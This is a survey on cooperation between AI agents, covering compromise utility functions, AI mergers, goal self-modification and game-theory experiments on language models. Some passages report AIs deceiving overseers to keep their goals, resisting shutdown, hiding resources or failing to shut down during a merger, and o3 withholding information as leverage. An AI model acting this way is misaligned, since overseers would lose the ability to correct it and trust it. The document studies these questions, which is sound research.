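Equal weights leave the welfarists with exactly what they would expect from racing. Both sides gain only if the welfarists' weight is between 0.50 and about 0.59. If the ecologists were more likely to win the race, they would accept a lower maximum for it. The weights therefore depend partly on what each side could get by refusing to cooperate. Waser's overgoal counts everyone's goals equally, but bargainers have no particular reason to choose equal weights.

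Equal weights also have no fixed meaning, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. If the welfarists multiplied all their numbers by 10, a machine with equal weights would give them everything.

Sometimes no choice of weight is enough to produce the deal the parties want. Rosa and Tom both wanted to toss a coin for their only well, which gave (9, 2) on her land and (2, 9) on his. A machine will always put the well on Rosa's land if it gives her utility a weight above one half, and on Tom's if the weight is below one half. At exactly one half, the two locations and the coin toss all score the same, so the farmers would have to order the machine to toss the coin. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, acknowledges that a weighted sum doesn't account for what the parties could get without a deal and may not pick out the particular division they want.

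### A compromise between opposites

If two parties are strictly opposed, a compromise goal has nothing to combine. Suppose *u*₂ = −*u*₁. The weighted sum is then

*w*·*u*₁ + (1 − *w*)·(−*u*₁) = (2*w* − 1)·*u*₁.

With equal weights this is always zero, so a machine with this goal would have no preference among outcomes. If *w* is 0.7, the goal becomes 0.4·*u*₁, which ranks outcomes exactly as the first party does. If *w* is 0.3, it becomes −0.4·*u*₁, which ranks them exactly as the second party does. With any unequal weights, the machine completely serves the side with the larger weight, so the other side would be foolish to help build it.

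Something similar happens with the steel if both machines have constant returns, because they are then strictly opposed over how to divide it. A joint machine that gave paperclips a weight of 0.51 would turn all the steel into paperclips. With diminishing returns, it would split the steel between paperclips and staples. If the utility of a share *x* is √*x*, for example, a weight of 0.6 gives the paperclip maker about 69 per cent of the steel and leaves the rest for staples.

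### Partners who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on probabilities, and Critch worked out what changes when they don't. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake equally or give it all to one of them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. The cake will appear red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

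Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility a fixed weight *w*. Giving her the whole cake scores 30*w*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot will split the cake whenever *w* is between one third and two thirds, and each will get 20. But both would prefer that Alice get the whole cake if it looks red and Bob get it if it looks green, because each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can give them both this much.

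The robot can do it by changing the weights after it sees the cake. Before then, it aims for the highest possible value of

*w* × (what Alice expects) + (1 − *w*) × (what Bob expects),

with each expectation based on that person's own beliefs. The part of this sum that concerns a red cake is

*w* × 0.9 × (Alice's utility if red) + (1 − *w*) × 0.1 × (Bob's utility if red).

Since the robot can choose a different action for each colour, it should maximise this part when it sees red. If the weights started equal, they are now 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling, so Alice gets the cake. In general, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it has observed.

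Over time, the weights shift towards whoever makes better predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and every day Alice gives a probability of 60 per cent to what the robot then sees, while Bob gives it 50 per cent. Alice's weight is 0.86 after ten days and above 0.99 after thirty, so the shared goal becomes almost entirely hers. Both can accept this rule at the start because each expects to predict better than the other. If greater intelligence improves an agent's predictions, it can help that agent take over a shared goal without changing what either party wants.

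Critch assumes that Alice and Bob have already learned what they can from each other and still disagree. He calls this assumption unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. She might then give up some of her weight in return for his information. Alice and Bob might also lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

### Merging into one agent

AI systems might take the idea of a compromise goal further by merging. Companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs have the same choice, and that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals when one knows something the other doesn't. A merged company avoids some of these problems, but its managers and employees may still pursue their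 own interests.

Two AIs could build a third one that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and property. They would have to check its goal only while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single agent. Minds that couldn't merge could rewrite themselves to have the same combined goal, while a trusted third party verified the change. This process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

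One participant in a LessWrong discussion described how two AIs might merge. They would agree on a design, build the new AI where both could monitor it, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. Another participant pointed out that one of them could cheat at the last step by not shutting down. Either AI might also cheat earlier by hiding some of its resources.

A completed merger would produce one agent with one final goal, but that goal would include only what the merging parties had bargained for. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live off their property among far more capable machines, because the machines would keep the peace with people through the same laws they used among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws among themselves. He also worried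 that an AI that let people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that didn't. This safety feature could then put it at a disadvantage against AIs that merged freely.

The weight each AI's goal received in a merger would depend on what the AIs could do to each other. A participant in the discussion gave the example of an AI with a button that could destroy half of what its partner valued. The AI might never press the button, but having it would give the AI's goal more weight in the merged AI. The likely outcome of a war would therefore shape the new goal even though the AIs would avoid fighting one.

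A merged AI may also neglect one party's goal entirely. Suppose it gives equal weight to two goals with constant returns, and each unit of energy adds 3 units of utility for the first goal or 1 for the second. It will spend all the energy on the first. A commenter on Dai's later post raised this problem and added that random events might decide which goal was easier to satisfy, so the parties couldn't be sure of correcting for it in advance. They could protect both goals by reserving some energy for each, but the new AI would then no longer just maximise the weighted sum.

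Dai's 2008 proposal averaged the AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. If Alice and Bob did this with equal weights, the robot would think red and green equally likely and split the cake. Each would get 20, which is less than the 27 each expected from the bet based on their own beliefs. Even perfectly trustworthy partners would need a better way to merge if they still disagreed about the facts.

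Critics also doubted that advanced AIs would have utility functions that anyone could write down and add up, since their preferences might be spread throughout a neural network. Dai answered that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that contained those preferences. He added that AIs with easily separated preferences might outcompete others because they could merge. This gives designers a reason to build such AIs, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build them.

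### One goal for a large universe

Merging requires the parties to meet, but Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents who will never meet should also pursue a common goal. He starts with a game based on one by Hofstadter, who proposed superrationality. Twenty people each decide, without communicating, whether to give everyone else $2 or take $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by taking.

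Suppose, however, that they all think alike, and that a participant treats her own choice as evidence about theirs. She should give if doing so raises her estimate of the probability that each of the 19 others gives by at least 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With only one other participant, giving would never be worthwhile, because she would forgo $5 and gain at most $2. Giving can be worthwhile among less similar participants if there are more of them. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea to a universe so large that it contains a great many agents who reason as we do.

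He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it further, for a gain of 1, or create a flourishing society full of art and science, which distant agents with other values would count as a gain of 100. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and terrible suffering, and can either add a little more art or greatly reduce the suffering. If the first agent's generosity raises the chance that the art lover is generous by more than one percentage point, the first agent expects to gain.

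Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. If they only did each other separate favours, they could miss some gains. Suppose agents in one place could make one more unit of art if they prevented 2 fewer units of suffering, while agents elsewhere could prevent 3 more units of suffering if they made one less unit of art. If both made the change, the total amount of art would stay the same and there would be one less unit of suffering. Agents who maximise the same sum miss no such gains, because they trade art against suffering at the same rate everywhere. Oesterheld would set the weights so that every participant gains equally from the compromise.

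This is the closest of these proposals to Waser's overgoal, because an agent would help others who could do nothing for it. Its generosity would be evidence that someone else was being generous to it. But the sum includes only the values of agents who reason this way. A weak creature that didn't would matter only as much as those agents cared about it. An agent also can't help others who don't care what happens in its part of the universe. And if two groups had equal weights and exactly opposite preferences, their terms in the sum would cancel out.

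Agents would also have to work out what distant strangers want. Oesterheld thinks they can get at least weak evidence about this, for example by studying how evolution and culture shape values. He calls the overall claim "extraordinary". He also expects superrationality to matter little in dealings between agents on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

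An agent that accepts the argument keeps its original final goal. It pursues the sum because it expects other agents to promote its values in return. If it learned that the universe was small, or that its choices gave it no evidence about other agents' choices, it would have no reason to continue. The common goal in Oesterheld's argument is therefore a compromise that the agents have never discussed and no one could enforce.

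### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent might go further and change its final goals, as Bostrom suggested with his example of an agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, examine when an AGI would do this. It has to expect the change to serve its present goal, which will usually be true only if it cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its goal.

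An agent can sometimes get more of what it wants now by changing its goal, because others may respond to the goal itself. If only behaviour mattered, a paperclip maker could do whatever produced the most paperclips without changing its goal. But Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a scanner that reads goals, who will shoot an agent unless it changes its goal. Pretending won't work, so the agent has to make the change.

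In the story that opens their paper, programmers become afraid of an AGI that wants paperclips. If they switched it off, it would produce none. It could promise to care about their welfare, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes half the weight. Later, it also gives weight to the rest of humanity, because outsiders might try to switch it off too. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

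This is the best case for thinking that cooperation could produce lasting concern for others. The AGI still cares about people after they have lost their power over it, which a mere ally would not. But this outcome depended on the programmers acting in time and on the AGI judging that it would probably be caught if it only pretended to change. If it had been able to deceive them, it would have kept its original goal. Miller and colleagues also accept that an AGI far stronger than everyone around it would have no need to change.

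An agent that changes its goal may lose control of how that goal changes later. Suppose the paperclip maker allies with a machine that wants thumbtacks, and both rewrite themselves to give equal weight to each product. A powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half the weight on each product, war is worth 10 and giving in is worth 15, so both machines give in. The original paperclip maker has now agreed to change its goal twice and wants to get rid of paperclips.

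The paperclip maker could have protected itself by adding a rule against later changes that were bad for paperclips. But a thumbtack maker might not trust a partner whose new concern for thumbtacks came with such a rule, because an agent's new goal is less reassuring to others when the agent protects its original goal more firmly.

Agents might also rewrite their goals in ways that make cooperation harder. For example, an agent could make itself hate any deal that gave it less than 80 per cent of what was at stake. If its partner made the same change, both would get nothing, as Rosa and Tom did when they each committed to demanding 60 per cent of the water.

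Miller and colleagues also describe how agents might come to have nearly the same goal. Suppose many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and any that falls slightly behind its rivals dies. Each can attract better allies by giving more weight to loyalty and less to its original goal. If loyalty makes up 50 per cent of one agent's goal and 51 per cent of another's, allies will prefer the second, other things being equal. Survivors then have to keep raising this percentage, unless they all agree to a limit. If one kind of goal is best for attracting allies and resources, only agents with almost exactly that goal survive.

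They stress that this is only a possibility. There may be no single best goal, because which goal does best can depend on what the other agents want. Suppose two agents dispute 4 units of food. An aggressive agent takes everything from a passive one, two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 1 each. When two thirds of the population is aggressive, both types do equally well on average. Passive agents do better if the aggressive share rises above that, and aggressive agents do better if it falls below, so competition preserves a mixture of goals.

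If every surviving agent's main goal is its own survival, the agents have the same kind of goal but not a shared one, because each wants a different agent to live. Miller and colleagues note that such convergence would make cooperation harder. Convergence on a goal like making paperclips would make cooperation easier, because paperclips made by any agent would advance every agent's goal. But the agents would then probably start to limit their competition, which would remove the pressure that had made their goals converge.

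### Competition as a source of cooperative values

Competition might also favour some goals without any agent choosing to change its own, because agents with those goals survive and spread. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge, an AI researcher, considers what would happen to human values if very many AIs competed. He responds to the fear in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* that competition forces everyone to give up whatever doesn't help them compete.

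Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it. He also argues that competition gave people many of the values they fear losing. Groups whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, so friendship and kindness can be an advantage. Anger and envy help people punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, and he thinks AIs might develop something similar.

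He expects this only under certain conditions:

- Power is roughly equal, so that a coalition can stop any one agent.
- Agents can gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating is possible, because many human values exist to prevent it.
- Agents meet repeatedly, remember what others did and have reputations.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best move in every situation, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

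In the two farmers' water game, repeated meetings can also help cooperative farmers to spread. Suppose some farmers hold back until their partner overpumps, while others always overpump. Each pair plays for *n* seasons. Two conditional cooperators get 2*n* each, and two cheats get *n* each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets *n* + 2 and the cooperator *n* − 1. If *x* is the share of cooperators and partners meet at random, cooperators do better on average when

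*x*(*n* − 1) > 1.

With eleven seasons, cooperators spread once they make up more than 10 per cent of the farmers. With three, they need to be more than half, and with two or fewer they can't do better than the other farmers. But this selection acts on how farmers treat their partners, so a farmer who likes his partner and one who wants only his partner's water do equally well if they both follow the rule.

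Millidge himself gives exceptions. Agents with completely opposed utility functions can have only zero-sum or negative-sum dealings, though he thinks most interactions aren't like this. An AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers will have fewer chances to trade than people, who want many things at different times. An agent more powerful than all the others together wouldn't need partners, but the strongest agent might need them if it had only 40 per cent of the power, because three rivals with 20 per cent each could combine to defeat it.

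Millidge also expects very capable AIs to cooperate more easily than people do. They could share their thoughts directly, never forget a betrayal and inspect each other's minds for signs of deceit. Generals who rebelled and officials who kept the taxes have often limited empires, but an AI could use copies of itself in those roles. He suggests that AIs might join together into "super-minds", much as single cells once formed animals. Other AIs would join a super-mind only if they found its values attractive, so he thinks it would be unlikely to care only about something like paperclips.

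A commenter disagreed about this last step. Suppose an AI wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power of a super-mind that wants paperclips. It might agree to merge if the new mind cared 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both could gain. The merged mind would still have a narrow goal, with a small concession to staples. If returns were constant, a weight of 1 per cent might get the AI that wants staples none, so it would do better to demand a guaranteed amount.

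### What competition might leave out

Several commenters argued that Millidge had explained cooperative behaviour but not caring. One distinguished people who value friendship for its own sake from those who act like friends because it benefits them. The second group may act out of habit, without calculating the benefit each time, but such habits are easy to drop. The commenter, for example, had used one kind of appointment calendar for years but switched as soon as someone suggested a better one. An AI that cooperated only out of habit would betray its allies soon after it noticed that it would benefit from doing so, though perhaps a little later than an AI that recalculated every time.

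Others asked whom the cooperation would include. Companies have reputations and make agreements, but a world of only companies would have no people in it. Humans have cooperated with one another while treating other animals badly. Millidge apparently replied, agreeing that competition doesn't always produce goodness. He thought cooperation might be a common result but needn't involve people or lead to values that people would call good.

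Another commenter doubted that evolution would produce the same values twice. Tool-using social animals might have developed instincts very different from ours, just as crabs and mice have very different legs. Millidge's argument requires only some instinct that keeps cooperation stable, and many instincts could do that. This supports his claim that cooperation can evolve repeatedly, but it weakens the claim that AIs would come to value what people value.

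Carlsmith worries that some values help an agent win because they make it ruthless or wasteful. People who want a good future might hope to copy their rivals' strategy and then spend the resources they gain on better things. A person who wants happy lives and an AI that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they made at the end. If both were wasting resources in a race for territory, both would gain by agreeing to slow down.

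He contrasts this AI with agents he compares to locusts, which want to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Burning everything in a galaxy might let such an agent reach the next one slightly sooner. A rival who wanted to use the galaxy later would have to give up that goal to copy the strategy, and couldn't persuade the locust to stop, because the locust wants to burn the galaxy. If burning galaxies let the locust's territory grow 1 per cent more than its rival's at each step, and they started out equal, the locust would have about 73 per cent of their combined territory after 100 steps and over 99 per cent after 500.

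This calculation assumes that territory never runs out and that neither side can stop the other from expanding. If defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering it, agents with other goals could keep what they had settled. One commenter thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage. Carlsmith is less confident. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent such agents from arising or to limit their growth, but warns that this could take enough central control to risk tyranny or stagnation.

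Locust-like agents might be intelligent, conscious and able to cooperate when it helped them grow. Selection could even leave a universe in which almost every agent had the same desire to grow. Carlsmith expects they would still fight wars, because they would all want to consume the same galaxies.

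## Experiments on ability and cooperation

Researchers have tested whether more able people, and later more able AI systems, cooperate more. A direct test of the claim about intelligence would use agents with unrelated final goals, raise their ability without changing those goals, and compare situations where everyone can gain with situations where not everyone can. Experiments so far have met only some of these conditions. In some, payments or rewards determine the participants' preferences. In others, researchers instruct a language model to pursue a goal, or describe a game and let the model's training determine its preferences.

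### People grouped by test score

The best evidence for the claim in people comes from *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019). In the study, 792 university students took tests of reasoning and personality, then came back two days later to play games for money. In some sessions, students with high reasoning scores played only with each other, as did those with low scores. The researchers didn't tell the students how they were grouped.

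Sessions usually lasted 45 minutes, and players got a new anonymous partner for each game. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.75, so it lasted four rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12.

High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring groups.

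Other groups played three games. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. The *battle of the sexes* resembles the earlier choice between two concerts, and the players do best by taking turns. The third game is a modified battle of the sexes that adds a compromise giving each player 48. The table shows what a player earns by keeping to the natural arrangement, and by breaking it once while the partner keeps to it.

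| Game | Keeping to it | Breaking it once | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | 50 | Large |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 48 | 52 | Large |
| Stag hunt | 48 | 25 | Not significant |
| Battle of the sexes | 48 and 25 in turn | 0 | Not significant |

Ability made a large difference only when cheating brought an immediate gain and a later loss. In the other two games, neither player had a reason to cheat once the pair had found a good arrangement, and both groups kept to it. In the battle of the sexes, high scorers started taking turns only somewhat sooner.

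Proto and colleagues trace much of the difference to lapses, in which a player defects straight after a round where both players cooperated. Low scorers were more likely to lapse. Across all players, only about 2.5 per cent of choices after mutual cooperation were lapses, but partners usually retaliated and the damage built up over the session. The researchers compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to follow it.

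When the researchers lowered the probability of another round to 0.5, cooperation stayed low even among high scorers, except in one session. The payoffs help explain this. Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until the partner defects. With a probability of 0.75, a conditional cooperator averages 48 a round against a similar partner, while a player who always defects averages only 31.25 against that partner. Against a partner who always defects, the conditional cooperator averages 21.75 and a defector 25. Conditional cooperation earns more on average than always defecting if at least 16 per cent of the other players use it. With a probability of 0.5, that share rises to 38 per cent.

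In the last five games at 0.5, 77 per cent of the low scorers always defected, which was the most profitable strategy given how the others played. But 44 per cent of low scorers also always defected at 0.75, when conditional cooperation would have earned them 28 per cent more. Greater ability can correct this kind of mistake.

Groups of low scorers cooperated about 14 percentage points less than groups that mixed high and low scorers, and each member earned about 3.5 units less per round. High scorers did about as well in mixed groups as among themselves. The researchers suggest that high scorers may have taught their partners to cooperate by responding consistently to what their partners did.

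Groups of people who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and concern for others, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round of a game, but the difference became small over the session. So reasoning ability mattered more than an inclination to cooperate once players had seen how others behaved. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

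In a follow-up experiment, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players trusted partners less when they knew those partners were less intelligent. In a battle of the sexes with only a small difference between the two payoffs, they tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination fell. In two early sessions of the original study, players had learned their own score and the group's average, with no obvious effect. Knowing that a particular partner is less intelligent may therefore matter more than knowing the group's average, although two sessions are weak evidence.

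In both experiments, the payments largely determined what the players wanted. Each player wanted money for themselves, so their interests differed, but their goals weren't unrelated in the way that making paperclips and making staples are. Both players could also gain something in every game. The results support the idea that ability helps people obtain such gains when they are tempted to cheat. They don't show what ability does for people who have nothing to gain from each other, or whether players would adopt a shared goal.

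### Learning agents in two video games

AI researchers found that greater ability could increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in another. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had pairs of small neural networks learn two simple video games by trial and error.

In the first game, Gathering, an agent got a point for every apple it collected. It could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no points, but removing it let the shooter collect apples without competition. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased their prey. When either wolf caught it, every wolf nearby got a reward, which was larger if both were there.

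The researchers varied the size of the networks as a rough measure of cognitive capacity. Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so smaller networks were less likely to learn it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier to learn than coordinating with a partner. In both games the extra capacity helped the agents learn the more difficult behaviour, which was hostile in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack.

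The researchers matched agents that had learned to be peaceful or cooperative against agents that had learned the opposite, and recorded the average scores. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas. Greater ability can therefore have opposite effects in two situations with the same payoff structure, depending on which behaviour is harder to carry out.

In both of these video games, agents that cared more about later rewards cooperated less. Patience has the opposite effect in the farmers' water game, where a patient farmer doesn't cheat because he cares about the cooperation he would lose. In Gathering, firing at a rival takes time now but brings more apples later, so a patient agent had more reason to fire. The agents also treated each other as part of the environment and didn't reason about how the other might respond.

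The agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone, because neither could have collected them all. The rewards completely determined each agent's preferences, but both agents wanted apples, so this too was a contest over a shared resource. The experiment shows that extra capacity can help agents both fight and cooperate, although these networks were tiny compared with current AI systems.

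### Language models that reason before they answer

Later researchers used language models, which can read a game's rules and play it without special training. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, models that reasoned at length before answering mostly cooperated less.

The main game was a *public goods game* with four players. Each player decides whether to keep some points or contribute them to a common fund, which the researchers double and divide equally among the players. If everyone contributes 100 points, each gets 200 back. But a player's own contribution of 100 points returns only 50 to that player, so a player who cares only about their own points should contribute nothing.

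GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials without extra reasoning, but in only 33 per cent when the researchers made it work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced its contributions by more than half.

They then compared four pairs of models. Each pair came from one developer, and one version reasoned at length while the other didn't. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

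| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in the OpenAI and Google models, but only slightly in Claude. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The prompts described the payoffs, but each model's training influenced how much weight it gave to its own points.

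In a single round, defecting gets a player more points whatever the others do, so the reasoning models may just have been better at identifying the choice that scores highest. The result counts against the idea that reasoning always makes agents generous, but it isn't evidence that reasoning makes them worse at finding gains from cooperation.

A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Groups of four models played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent.

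The o1 models missed large gains, but they didn't know how many rounds they would play, only that "future interactions are uncertain", as the prompt put it. GPT-4o also contributed almost every time in single-round games, so its success over ten rounds may have come from a habit of cooperating rather than a better understanding of repeated games. All the players faced the same payoffs and could gain together, and none had a goal unrelated to the others'.

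### Changing the rules of the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the rules as well as the models, testing six models in four games that tempt players to defect. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Rosa and Tom's water game. In single rounds, all six models defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length.

The researchers then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile. Models could play repeatedly with the same partner, or see how a new partner had treated others. They could also sign contracts or let a mediator decide for them. In the water game, a contract could work like the earlier fine for overpumping, except that the farmer who overpumped would pay the other farmer.

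A mediator could announce that it will hold back for both farmers if both let it decide, but that if only one does, it will overpump for that farmer. If Rosa uses the mediator, Tom gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by acting for himself. If she doesn't, the mediator overpumps for him, so he gets the same as if he had overpumped himself. Tom therefore never does worse by using the mediator than by acting for himself.

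Contracts and mediators were the most effective at producing cooperation between capable models. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. In simulated populations where higher-earning models became more common, this selection increased cooperation under the new rules. Google's Gemini 3 models did best overall.

The researchers told the models to pursue their own payoffs, and most of the models' explanations appealed at least partly to self-interest. This is good evidence that models can cooperate for selfish reasons when the rules reward it. But comparing the models doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because models from different developers differ in much more than ability.

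Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each of these sets of rules can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Strictly opposed players have no such outcome, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. None of the four games tests that case, because all the players in each game can gain by cooperating.

Telling an agent about its partner can have a similar effect to changing the rules. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

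Models that put more effort into reasoning followed the formal theory of cooperation between similar agents more closely. Reasoning can lead a model to cooperate if it thinks its partner will probably make the same choice, as superrationality suggests. But such cooperation became very difficult with more than two players. The prompts gave the models payoffs and an abstract similarity score, and did not assign them unrelated goals.

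### Differences between developers and generations

Some stronger models cooperate more than weaker ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma had a known length of ten rounds. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got 0.

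Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic thinking. Cooperation varied more with a model's developer than with its size, generation or reasoning ability.

Within some model families, larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its larger models about 70 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini cooperated 1.5 and 6.3 per cent of the time, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

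Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. These opposite changes between older and newer models would be hard to explain if ability alone determined cooperation.

The last round offers some evidence about motives, because a defector no longer has to fear retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. This is consistent with an agent that wants points and cooperates only while it expects something in return. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

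The payoffs were the same for every model, so they can't explain these differences. Training seems to have given the models different dispositions, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen if two models had the same preferences and one was more intelligent. The results also come from games in which both sides could gain by cooperating, and the researchers didn't give the models unrelated goals.

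A high cooperation rate can also mean that a model isn't responding to incentives. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled partners. This makes sense, because a player has less to gain from building trust with someone they won't meet again. Most of the models cooperated more than people, and barely less with shuffled partners than with the same one. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent with shuffled partners.

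These models had no monetary stake in the game, and their training shaped how they treated the payoffs. A model that always cooperates will do well with another like it, but a selfish partner can exploit it. We can learn little from its record about whether it can recognise when cooperation would benefit it, or how it would deal with an agent whose goals were unrelated to its own.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer records of past play tended to make language models less cooperative in four such games, even though a player who remembers past rounds can reward cooperation and punish cheating. The effect varied widely. Without explicit reasoning, two of Meta's Llama models cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whether the record included no past rounds or 80. As in the other games, the payoffs were the same for all the models, and training determined how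 they responded to them. The experiment varied how much the models could recall but not their goals, so it provides no evidence about how unrelated goals affect cooperation.

### When helping costs nothing

In most of these games, a player gives up something by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removed that sacrifice. Ten agents worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Others in the group held most of the pieces an agent needed, and they could send copies and keep the originals without losing anything. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

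A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting its work promptly. The table's first column shows the scores of eight language models as a percentage of that total. In each run, all ten agents used the same model. The next two columns show the scores when a program either sent all the requests or answered them all. The last two show how much each model's original score changed with each of two remedies.

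| Model | Score | Program sends requests | Program answers requests | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | +21% | +10% |
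| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | +64% | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse in this game than the less capable o3-mini. Across the eight models, the researchers found no significant relationship between performance and a general measure of capability, but with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Some models failed because they didn't share, and others because they handled the work badly. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. But o3 reached only 15 per cent when a program sent the requests and it had to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did well when a program sent the requests but poorly when it had to send them itself.

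The private notes of o3 also suggest that it withheld information on purpose. About 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as a "great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained nothing of this kind.

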